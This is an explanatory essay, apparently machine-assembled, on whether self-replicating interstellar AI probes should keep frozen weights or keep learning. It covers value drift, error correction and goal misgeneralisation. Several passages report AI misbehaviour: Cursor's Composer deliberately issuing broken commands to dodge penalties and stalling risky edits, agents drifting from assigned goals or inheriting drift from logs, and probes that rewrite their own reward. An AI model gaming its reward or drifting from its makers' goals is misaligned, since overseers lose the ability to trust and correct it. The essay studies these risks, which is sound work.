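# Frozen Weights or Continual Learning in Self-Reproducing AI Settlers

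## What is the choice between a frozen and a learning settler?

A settler is an autonomous machine, run by artificial intelligence (AI), that travels to another star, builds there from local materials and makes copies of itself. Some copies travel on to further stars. A settler and the chain of copies descended from it form a lineage. Nobody has built a settler, but engineers have worked on the idea for decades under the name "von Neumann probe", after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed a theory of machines that construct other machines. Robert Freitas designed such a probe in 1980 on very conservative assumptions. According to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), its self-copying part would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to make a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg think far smaller machines are feasible, and they model one that weighs 30 grams, including the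 AI and the manipulator arms.

Before a settler leaves, its makers have to decide whether the AI on board will keep learning. Stopping its learning at launch makes the values they gave it easier to preserve, but it may fail in a star system with conditions nobody foresaw. Continued learning lets it adapt to such conditions but may also change the goals it pursues.

### Why home cannot correct a settler

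Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is about 4.4 light years away, so a settler there would wait nearly nine years for an answer to a question it radioed home. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, point out that a modern probe that meets something new essentially waits for orders from mission control, and that the light delay rules this out at Alpha Centauri. The delay also grows as a lineage spreads. At the pace of Freitas's design, a settler 250 light years out could build an entire copy of itself in the time it took to get one answer from home.

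The makers know only what the settler reports, so if its values change, they depend on the changed machine to report the change. By the time they notice, some of its copies may have left for other stars. The makers could transmit a repaired version of the AI, but it would be designed for the settler as it was years earlier, and it would work only if the settler still accepted repairs from home.

### Weights, training and freezing

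Most current AI systems are neural networks, in which a very large number of simple units pass signals to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them little by little until inputs lead to useful behaviour, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The network's knowledge, abilities and tendencies are all stored in these weights.

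Frozen weights stay the same after launch. The machine can still read, remember and reason, because these use the weights without changing them.

AI developers already freeze their systems routinely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a four-step process in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, test it for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and release it. Praising a chatbot in conversation doesn't change its weights, though developers may use public feedback to train the next version, which goes through the same steps. Freezing is attractive because people use the same model that was tested. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust".

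Even on Earth, a frozen model's knowledge becomes outdated after its training cutoff, as *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Retraining the model from scratch on newer data costs too much to do often, and repeatedly training an existing network on new material tends to damage its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

In November 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude still needed retraining before they could learn anything permanently, according to TGRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda yeni dönem*. Google researchers have a method for moving what a model picks up during use into its long-term weights, in a scheduled offline phase they call sleep. They publicised it on 27 October, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes it as a design Google has yet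 to ship. Elon Musk announced in February that Grok 4.2 "is able to learn rapidly". According to LatestLY's *Grok 4.2 Release Candidate Public Beta Now Available* (2026), this meant weekly improvements with release notes, which sounds like frequent new versions.

The closest thing to continual learning in commercial use is probably Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current model, turns their reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. The weights stay fixed between releases, so this is the usual routine of training, testing and release, done much faster.

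In November 2026, researchers from six American universities let a model edit its own 27 billion weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Earlier that month, researchers at MIT had the much larger GPT-6 Astra edit a small model. It changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and the small model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This suggests that the number of weights changed is a poor measure of how far a settler has strayed.

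### Three ways to adapt

A machine with frozen weights can still adapt. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts adaptation by what it changes.

Suppose a settler finds that the ice at its landing site wears out its drills. Within a session, it can work out the cause and slow down. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect ends with the session. The settler can also store a note, "drill slowly in the pale ice", that later sessions and any copy that inherits its files can read. Or it can change its weights by training its network on thousands of hours of drilling, until it drills well without the note.

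Pacchiardi and colleagues use "continual learning" for all three, and reserve "frozen" for systems that adapt in none of these ways. Below, unless qualified, "continual learning" has its narrower, common meaning of learning during use that changes the weights. A settler with frozen weights, by contrast, could still learn within a session and keep notes.

Mistakes are much easier to correct in a model's notes than in its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an engineer can delete a harmful document from a model's store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

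How well notes work depends on the machine that writes them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how its Claude models keep notes, and *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), on the Hungarian site Qubit, gives the details. Two models played the video game Pokémon Red for about ten thousand steps, each with a folder it could write in. The older one, Sonnet 3.7, filled 413 files with nearly a million characters, spent more and more of its time tidying them, and won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. The newer Fable 5 wrote ten files and won four badges. It mostly recorded what the game would not show it again, such as strategies it had already tried. Fable 5 may also be the better player, so the notes may not explain the whole gap. But a model's judgement about what is worth writing down is in its weights,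 so a frozen settler keeps the judgement it had at launch.

### Beliefs, goals and behaviour

A man buys fish for his elderly mother every Friday because he wants her to enjoy her dinner. One week he learns that the fish has been making her ill, so he buys chicken. His belief about the fish has changed, but his goal has not. Suppose instead that he has learned nothing about the fish, but has come to care more about saving money than about his mother's dinner, and buys chicken because it is cheaper. In both cases the fishmonger sees only that the man has stopped coming, so he cannot tell whether a belief or a goal has changed.

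The makers of a settler, light years away, want its beliefs to change, since it has a new star system to learn about. An agent's world model is the part of it, or the information in it, that predicts what will happen, and a settler with a poor one will not last long. But the makers fear value drift, a change in what the agent pursues that they did not intend.

In the Pokémon study, Claude's behavior changed after it corrected a false belief in its notes. Claude had to cross a cave system from west to east. It had wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so when it left the building it assumed it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic's researchers then had the model review its notes offline, a step they call dreaming, and it corrected the entry after comparing the notes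 with the session log. It went straight back into the cave and reached the city beyond in a little under two thousand steps. TecnoAndroid's *Claude e il dreaming* adds that the process did not change the model's internal parameters. Claude's goal and weights stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from the corrected note.

### Copying errors and learned changes

A settler's values might change because something damages the record of them, a problem engineers can handle well. They might also change because the machine has processed new information as its designers intended.

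Suppose a settler keeps its weights in several separate stores and compares them once a year, resetting any bit (a single 0 or 1) on which they disagree to the majority value. Let *p* be the chance that a given bit in one store flips during the year, say one in a million, and suppose the stores fail independently. With three stores, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip the same bit, which has a chance of about 3*p*², or three in a trillion. A network of 27 billion weights, at 16 bits each, holds some 430 billion bits, so roughly one wrong bit a year would still get through. With seven stores, the chance per bit falls to about 35*p*⁴, and the settler could expect its first wrong bit after tens of billions of years. Error-correcting codes protect the weights with much less storage. The main worry is the assumption of independence, because one accident could ruin every store at once,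 and the remedy is to keep the stores far apart.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) rely on the same technique when they argue that AI would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values without loss for millions or even billions of years. They add that values could still drift, because an agent has to learn facts about the world and revise its rules of thumb to pursue any goal. If its goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as an explicit formula that scores outcomes, learning might not change them. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems do too, the three see no firm basis for confidence that new experience would never change the systems' values.

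Error correction does not protect against this kind of change. Training is meant to produce new weights, and a settler that trains itself on a century of mining will copy its new weights into every store and every descendant with the same near-perfect accuracy. If those weights carry a changed goal, error correction preserves it. Comparing them with the launch version would not help much, because the comparison would flag everything the settler had learned, including its knowledge of the local geology, without showing which changes had shifted a belief and which a goal.

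Composer gives a small example of training that ran as written and still went wrong. Cursor's engineers at first threw out training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, since a discarded example could not count against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. It is hard to say whether its goals had changed or only its habits, and the distinction may mean little for a system of that kind. Neither behavior came from a bit flip. The engineers were monitoring the model and changed the reward.

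### The case for each side

The makers of a settler can test it for as long as they like before launch, but not afterward. If its weights are frozen, the machine that lands is the one they tested, and so is its ten-thousandth descendant. If it keeps learning, the tests describe an increasingly outdated version of it. The two kinds of failure also seem unequal, because a settler that cannot cope stops and only one expedition is lost, while a settler that copes very well after its values have drifted keeps making copies.

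Freezing the weights might also limit a settler less than it seems to. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the optimists' view that changing a model's weights may be unnecessary. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, and a model can hold six months of experience in its context window, the model can learn the job with its weights frozen. A settler would need centuries of experience rather than months, but it could keep notes and would have long stretches of time to reread them.

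Freezing a settler's weights preserves its ignorance along with its values, and the case for learning starts there. Hein and Baxter expect a pre-trained system to perform poorly in surroundings unlike its training data, and those are the surroundings that matter for a settler. Every copy has the same gaps, so a problem that one settler cannot solve will probably stop its descendants too. Notes help with facts but less with skills, and their quality is limited by the frozen judgement that selects them.

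A defender of learning can also deny that the failures are so unequal. A frozen settler may do well enough to reproduce while holding a false belief that its weights keep leading it back to, and the error then spreads through the lineage just as a drifted goal would. Claude never stopped trying to reach the city beyond the cave, but because of a wrong note in its folder, it walked away from the city until one line was corrected. A mistake in a frozen settler's weights can't be corrected that way.

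## Do frozen weights keep a settler's goals fixed?

Anyone with the original file can confirm, bit for bit, that a settler's frozen weights have not changed. Its goals are harder to pin down because they depend partly on what it has read and written since launch, which freezing does not restrict. The weights also may never have contained the goal its makers intended.

### What freezing secures

Normal operation doesn't change a frozen settler's weights, so any difference between two copies means damage. After a settler builds a copy of itself, it can compare the two sets of weights bit by bit before switching the new machine on.

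With frozen weights, the makers' tests stay valid for every descendant, and so would findings from interpretability research, which studies which parts of a network produce which behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that present interpretability methods assume a network that stays the same. If the makers had found the parts that make the settler stop work on command, they could count on the same parts being in a copy 250 light years away. But they could not be sure they had tested the settler in every situation the copy might meet.

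Frozen weights also help keep sibling settlers alike. Finnveden and colleagues worry that if distant parts of an institution each keep their own version of its values, those versions may become slightly different and lead to conflict. Settlers with the same frozen weights at least start from the same dispositions, so one can make a fair guess at what another would do by working out what it would do in the other's place.

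A settler with intact weights must also compute with them correctly, and radiation upsets processors as well as memory. Finnveden and colleagues describe the simplest remedy, which is to break the computation into steps, run each step on several processors, and keep the majority answer. Suppose each processor gets a step wrong once in 1,000 times and, in the worst case, all the processors that fail give the same wrong answer. By the same arithmetic as for stored weights, a vote of three processors goes wrong about 3 times in a million. With five processors, three have to fail. This can happen in ten ways, each with a chance of one in a billion, so about one vote in 100 million goes wrong. Each further pair of processors cuts the error rate by a factor of roughly 300, so the number of processors needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the length of the computation. Running a million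 times as many steps at the same overall risk would take about six more processors per step.

Error-correcting codes can protect stored data with fewer bits than whole copies need. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) mentions the Golay code, which stores 12 bits of data with 11 check bits. There are 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 ways to damage at most three of the 23 bits, including no damage, and 11 check bits can take exactly 2,048 values. The code matches each pattern of damage to a different value, so the machine can identify the damage and undo it. At the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, a block is beyond repair about 9 times in a billion. Storing five copies of the 12 bits and taking a majority vote would use 60 bits instead of 23 and fail more than ten times as often.

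These figures again hold only if errors are independent, but five processors running the same frozen weights share every flaw in them. If a flaw leads to a bad decision, all five vote for it, so voting doesn't catch the error.

### The dispute over mutating probes

Much of the early thinking about errors in self-copying machines came out of an argument about whether aliens exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation a little more advanced than ours would explore the galaxy with self-copying probes, because it would have to pay for only the first few. The Centauri Dreams article *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) gives his estimate that the probes would fill the galaxy in 300 million years. The galaxy is far older than that and we see no probes, so Tipler concluded that we are alone.

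Several of his critics replied that such machines would not stay as their makers built them. Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters from March 1982, includes one by Gregory Benford, who wrote that the probes would mutate as living things do, because "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction". Cosmic rays would gradually alter them, and they might change their motivations and compete with their makers for raw materials, or even return to destroy the planet that built them. Benford thought a wise society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). Another letter, from three members of the Nadj family, predicted that the probes would lose the ability to recognise one another and start cannibalising their own kind for parts. It added that an infallible system would need infinite energy. Even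 if that is true, a lineage needs only a system that fails rarely enough, and the voting arithmetic shows how easily it can get one.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author William Newman made the best-known reply in 1983, arguing that no sensible civilisation would build the probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that they assumed a much higher rate of reproduction than Tipler had, so they disagreed with him partly about that rate and partly about mutation. According to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), they feared that a mutated probe might wipe out its home world, or escape the limits on its reproduction and become a technological cancer that turned the whole galaxy into probes.

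Tipler had conceded the danger in the paper they were attacking, and had answered that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions so deep that a mutated copy never works. Wiley suggests that "a simple checksum might suffice". A checksum is a short number computed from a long file so that a change to the file almost certainly changes the number. A newly built probe could compute the checksum of its own program, compare it with the value its designers fixed, and shut down for good if the two differed.

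Wiley also argues from biology. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, one per star. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop cancer. If probes copied themselves only as reliably as cells do, the risk for the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer. This assumes that copying a probe is no more likely to go badly wrong than dividing a cell, which nobody can check.

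The small number of generations needed is a better reason for calm. Errors accumulate from parent to child, but Ellery calculates that if every probe makes two more in each generation, 24 generations produce 424 billion probes, enough for every star in the galaxy. No design has to be copied more than 24 times in a row. In a later abstract, *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), Ellery (2024) puts the figure at 23 and notes that repair is much easier for a machine than for an organism. A cell has to use energy to physically mend its DNA, while a computer only has to flip a bit back.

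Tipler's side has the stronger argument on copying errors. Random damage is unlikely to produce a self-copying machine with changed goals, although Sagan and Newman were right that such a machine would be a disaster.

### A checksum and a settler that learns

Ellery's 2022 article goes further than protecting the program. It proposes making the probe's neural networks read-only to prevent learning, so that the probe "cannot deviate from its programmed instructions". A page earlier, Ellery explains that a probe needs a high degree of autonomy to adapt to different stars, and that adapting implies learning or evolving. It is hard to prevent learning and still allow this adaptation.

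A checksum, like a comparison with the launch version, cannot show whether a weight was changed by a century of training on drilling or by a cosmic ray. If every copy that fails the check has to shut down, the lineage loses everything it learned by training. If the settler is allowed to issue a new checksum for its new weights, the check will also protect any change in its goals. So makers can rely on a checksum only if they have already decided to freeze the weights.

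Wiley also has a defence that does not depend on checksums. Wiley argues that a really advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person and would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. Wiley adds that if we cannot imagine the cancer scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, we should not expect it of probes either.

The test seems fair for runaway copying, but for values it gives the opposite answer. After ten thousand years, the descendants of a party of wise humans could want things the founders would have hated, without any step along the way having seemed mad to the people taking it. A parent whose own values had shifted would see nothing abnormal in a child who shared them.

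### Notes that change what a settler does

The Pokémon study showed that a machine with frozen weights can change its behavior because of a single line in its notes. Nobody would object to the correction Claude made, but a settler could write notes that people would object to.

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) gives a reason to worry that an AI's goals could change as it learns. (LLM stands for large language model, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person in all areas.) Herd expects developers to give language models lasting memory because it is so useful, just as most jobs require an employee to keep learning after the first day. A model that remembers its own conclusions builds up beliefs over time, and a few of those beliefs will change what it treats as important. Herd compares this to a child who becomes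 a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

Herd's example for AI is a system trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. It later concludes by reasoning that "people" includes some animals, or some AIs, and stores that conclusion. Its training and weights are unchanged, but it now applies its values to a different set of beings.

The kinds of memory Herd has in mind include further training, which changes the weights, but also summaries of the current task and a searchable store of past experience, which don't. The argument therefore applies to a frozen settler too. Suppose its makers trained it to build homes for the people who will come after it. For three hundred years, only its own copies come. It reflects on this and writes a note: "The people who come after are our descendants." Every later machine in that branch reads the note and builds workshops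 instead of the homes its makers wanted, even though its weights are identical to the original's.

In practice, a changed reading of the goal would be as bad for the makers as a changed goal, even if only a belief has changed, as with the man who stopped buying fish for his mother. He could take her to a doctor to find out whether the fish was making her ill. But no instrument on board can measure who counts as "the people who come after", and the makers, who know what they meant, are too far away to consult in time.

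Herd doesn't claim to have much evidence. Some chatbot users have reported a persona, often named Nova, that claims to be self-aware and to want to survive. Other people have left language models talking to one another at length until they produced radical statements, in one case a plan for a revolution. Herd had not looked closely into these reports and calls the signals noisy. Herd wanted a proper test, in which an agent with an ordinary memory system lives in a text-based virtual world while researchers watch how its beliefs change.

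Herd also expects reflection to change an agent's values, and a settler would have centuries to reflect. An agent with many loosely connected values might think them over until they fitted together and then stopped changing. The result could be good or bad, and Herd thinks it is hard to predict.

Forbidding the dangerous notes is hard because, as Herd says, nobody knows how to separate them neatly from the useful ones. Wiping all the notes would return a frozen settler to its launch condition, but it would also erase the map, the parts list and three centuries of experience with the local ice. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could decide questions by majority vote. This removes random drift, such as an odd conclusion one settler drew from an unusual experience. But if settlers with the same weights tend to draw the same conclusion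 whenever nobody comes for three hundred years, the vote won't correct it, because most of the voters will have reached it.

### Experiments with goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) have since run controlled tests of a related problem. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, they had language models trade stocks in a simulation. They gave each agent a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of everything a model reads, and then exposed it to pressure towards competing goals. The weights stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour had to come from the growing record of the session.

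The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in the hardest setting. Every model tested drifted at least a little. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to fall into patterns as the context grew longer, so an agent that had spent a long time doing one thing tended to keep doing it.

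Those models were from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in the same trading simulation and found that they mostly held to their goals, even under deliberate pressure. But when the newer models started partway through, with a record of earlier trades by a weaker agent that had already drifted, many that had resisted pressure on their own continued the drift. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently. How reliably a model obeyed the system prompt over other instructions in general was a poor predictor of whether it would resist. There were early signs of the same effect in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to decide which patients to treat first.

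This second result matters more for a lineage than the first, because a settler's copies would routinely inherit their parent's records. A capable copy with perfect weights might read two hundred years of logs and continue whatever settlers seem to do. One simple precaution would be to pass on facts about the star system without the history of decisions, though a successor often most needs the reasons behind those decisions.

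The trading agents had their goal in writing, and a goal trained into the weights may be steadier. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), by Saebo and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. They gave coding agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a system prompt rule that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security, and counted how often the agents broke it during realistic programming tasks. The agents broke the rule more often when it went against values that the models hold strongly, such as privacy and security. They also broke it more often as context accumulated and as pressure from the surrounding code increased.

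So the agents drifted from their written orders towards the tendencies they had acquired in training. That is encouraging for makers who get the training right, but it also suggests that a mission statement stored on board will do little to restrain a settler whose weights incline it to something else.

These tests all ran for hours at most, on models built to follow users' instructions. They show that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed conduct. We cannot infer from them how much a frozen machine would drift in a thousand years, and the improvement between 2024 and 2026 suggests that the amount of drift depends heavily on the model.

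### A wrong goal, faithfully kept

The threats discussed so far come from outside the weights, but the weights may also hold the wrong goal from the start.

Training rewards behaviour, so if the intended goal and a simpler one lead to the same actions in every training situation, training cannot distinguish them, and the system may learn the simpler one. It will then pass its tests but go wrong in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

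In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran, jumped and dodged monsters very well, but it often went straight past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, or something close to that, which during training had looked exactly like pursuing the coin.

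This agent kept all its skills and used them for the wrong purpose. If it had simply become confused, it would have fallen into a pit. A settler out of its depth might break down in a new star system, but one that failed in this way would thrive there while pursuing the wrong goal.

More varied training should help, but it matters how training scores mistakes. Suppose the coin lies somewhere unusual in one training level out of 1,000, and the agent always runs to the end. It misses one coin in 1,000, so its average score is 99.9% of the maximum, and training to raise the average would barely change this behavior. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score on that level, so on the unusual level it is as large as it can be. A training method that aims to minimize the worst regret would therefore focus on that level.

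In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that a system trained nearly to the best average score can still pursue the wrong goal, but that in their setting a system trained nearly to the smallest worst-case regret cannot. In small grid-world games, ordinary training on randomly varied levels produced agents with the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were less prone to this, though they didn't always find the ideal behaviour.

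This is good news for a settler's makers, but this kind of training can make heavy use of a rare situation only if it can generate that situation. Suppose that in every simulated star system, the settlers that built the most homes also mined the most ore. A settler might then learn to care about ore. No test in those simulations would reveal this, and regret would be zero on every level, because the right and wrong goals would always have earned the same score. At a star with a single small planet, the settler might then mine away the ground meant for the houses.

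If a settler cares about ore although its makers wanted houses, freezing its weights preserves that goal as well as it would have preserved the right one. The checksum matches, the weights match those of its siblings, and error-correcting codes repair any cosmic ray damage that might have changed the goal. The settler could even read in its mission statement that its makers wanted houses, but this would give it no reason to stop pursuing ore. Continued learning would not correct the goal by itself either, because someone or something on the spot would have to reward houses over ore, and the makers are light years away.

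## Can a frozen settler cope with a star system nobody foresaw?

Even if its makers succeed in giving the settler the goal they intended, it still has to mine, build and copy itself at a star nobody has visited, using what it knew at launch and what it can learn without changing its weights. Hein and Baxter's 2018 analysis implies that such a machine would fail almost completely. Language models have changed a good deal since then, so the argument needs another look.

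### Explorers and Philosophers

Hein and Baxter sort AI probes by what the probes can do on arrival. An Explorer carries out a mission defined beforehand, in a star system its makers already know from telescopes, and makes spare parts from a fixed list. A Philosopher plans its own programme in unexplored circumstances. It forms and tests hypotheses about things nobody expected, and can build further probes from local resources, including copies of itself. A Founder builds on the scale of a human colony, and an Ambassador deals with any aliens.

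A settler has to do the work of a Philosopher and a Founder. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, suggested that building infrastructure from local resources might take an AI about as capable as a person.

To compare the probes, Hein and Baxter borrow a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who named it pragmatic general intelligence. It is an agent's average performance over the environments and goals that matter:

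Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T)

The agent, π, is a rule that chooses its next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. μ is an environment, g is a goal and T is a length of time. V is the reward the agent can expect for pursuing that goal in that environment over that time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two terms set how much each case counts. ν(μ) is the importance of the environment, for instance how likely the probe is to land there, and γ(g, μ) is the importance of the goal in that environment. Σ adds up all the cases, and Π is the total.

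Hein and Baxter then write ν_solsys for the mix of environments in our solar system, and assume a similarity score that is 1 when two mixes are the same and lower otherwise. They conclude that the Explorer's Π falls to 0 as the similarity between the new star's mix and the solar system's falls to 0.

Suppose the only goal is to build a working copy, and a settler's expected reward is 0.9 in places like the solar system and 0.02 elsewhere. Its Π is about 0.86 if 95% of the places it might land are like the solar system, and about 0.06 if only 5% are.

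An on-board 3D printer gives an Explorer more possible actions, but Hein and Baxter argue that training still fixes the list of actions in advance. The printer could even do harm, since a probe that prints a bigger telescope may shift its centre of mass, burn more fuel to compensate and wear out sooner.

Hein and Baxter suggest, among other designs for the Philosopher, a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code whenever it finds a proof that the change would earn it more reward. By construction it should do at least as well as the Explorer everywhere. Unlike the Explorer, it could cope with surprises by rewriting any part of itself, but that includes the function that defines reward, so its goals could change too. They leave open how anyone could be sure that it would not take harmful actions.

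### What the formula assumes

Hein and Baxter assume that an Explorer earns almost no reward in any environment far enough from its training, and their conclusion follows directly from that premise. The formula restates the premise without adding evidence for it. The Explorer they had in mind is a deep learning program for tasks such as recognising features in images. It learns nothing during use, and they don't count it as an agent in the full sense.

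No real star system has a similarity of 0, because iron melts at the same temperature everywhere and a lever works the same way. A new system can differ in its mix of materials, its gravity, its radiation and how all these combine. Those differences are enough to wreck an expedition, but a settler that knows physics and chemistry can still apply that knowledge there.

The definition of π also allows a frozen machine to learn. The agent's next action depends on its whole history, so a fixed rule such as "if the last three drills broke, drill more slowly" can produce new behaviour as the history grows. Goertzel's version of the measure includes memory actions, which cover something like taking notes. A language model with frozen weights fits this definition, but we have to measure how much reward it would earn in an unfamiliar place. If the settler in the example could score 0.5 in unfamiliar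 places instead of 0.02, its Π would be 0.52 even when 95% of the places were unfamiliar.

### How far models learn without new weights

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well language models learn from material they have never seen. Experts wrote 500 documents full of new knowledge, such as the complete legal system of an invented country, and set 1,899 tasks that depended on them. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average when given the documents, while a model without them solved under 1%. The best of the ten, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The ten models did worst, at 11.8%, on the tasks closest to a settler's work, which involved discovering laws in experimental data or reasoning about an unfamiliar simulated environment.

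Many of the failures came from models ignoring information they had been given. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve ways of helping models with the same benchmark, and none gave more than limited gains over showing them the whole document. The paper also traced about 17,500 detailed task requirements back to their source and found 95.5% of them in the material, most of them stated outright.

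These results look bad for a frozen settler, but AI models have since done much better on a different kind of test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the aim, work out the rules and plan. In July 2026 the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 30.16%, for Claude Opus 5. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, and on 17 November GPT-6.2 reached 100%.

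ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. When it could run code, it built small tools. In one maze game it started with a route-finding program, added rules for fighting guards and then a model of the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra's weights did not change during a game, and it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

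Astra scored much higher when it could carry its reasoning forward. When it kept only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%, and it scored 17.5% at a low reasoning-effort setting. When the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A settler that starts each session with only its notes may therefore be much less able than one that keeps its reasoning. Frozen weights give a lineage an advantage, since a copy with identical weights should be able to use its parent's saved reasoning directly.

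ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have rules that never change, actions with predictable results, and a definite end. A mine has none of these properties. Small models also still do badly on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, which matters if the makers want a settler weighing a few grams.

Progress on these games came from new weights, which OpenAI and its rivals trained on Earth. No model on the list improved permanently by playing. A frozen settler's ability to learn without changing its weights therefore comes from those weights, so its makers have to build that ability in before launch.

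### Running out of room

A settler will accumulate more experience than it can read at one time. *When Memories Get Good* gives a rough estimate for a model with a million-token context window. If each task uses half the window and leaves 1,000 tokens of notes, and the model does ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. The essay predicts that a new model will come out about then, inherit the notes and compress them.

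A frozen settler has no successor model to wait for. At the same rate, it would write about 1.1 billion tokens in 300 years, some 2,200 times the free half of the window. It would have to compress its notes heavily or keep them in a library and search it. Searching works only if the settler realises it needs a particular note. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test of this kind of ability, which includes bringing up facts that are only implicitly relevant, updating stale beliefs and recognising gaps in one's own knowledge. For example, a settler that noted brittle ground while drilling should remember it three decades later when it plans a landing pad.

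Reading more does not always help either. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system's abilities can decay over many sessions, and that a store of notes can reinforce its own biases because the system keeps retrieving the same entries and acting on them.

### Byrnes's case for changing the weights

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that notes and long context windows cannot replace the deepest kind of learning. His examples are a person spending 20 years in a new career and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. No set of notes, he argues, would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old world expert. He adds that people have spent thousands of years building new fields on earlier ones without being handed the results. Byrnes says that a country of human geniuses sealed away for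 a century would develop entirely new sciences, but a sealed group of language models with fixed weights would not.

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, a language model is trained on text that contains no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. It is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked to extend the field. Byrnes predicts that it would fail.

A language model writes one token at a time, passing signals once through its layers for each token. Each layer can use only what lower layers have worked out about the new token and the earlier text. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors (the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks), the model has to make sense of matrices, then of multiplying them, then of eigenvectors, each in a higher layer than the last. If a new concept takes five layers, a 100-layer network can build at most twenty new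 concepts on top of one another. At the next token it starts again from the first layer, with the same weights. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks matrices are familiar and she can start from there.

One commenter on the post replied that a model can write down its conclusions, so that on the next pass its bottom layers can read what its top layers worked out. Developers could train a model to write explanations suited to itself, and to notice when an explanation isn't working and try another. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook for the model to read, and that it still has only a single pass to make sense of them. Byrnes doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors that quickly to a model that had never encountered matrices. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes a similar view more tentatively, suggesting that learning in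 context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

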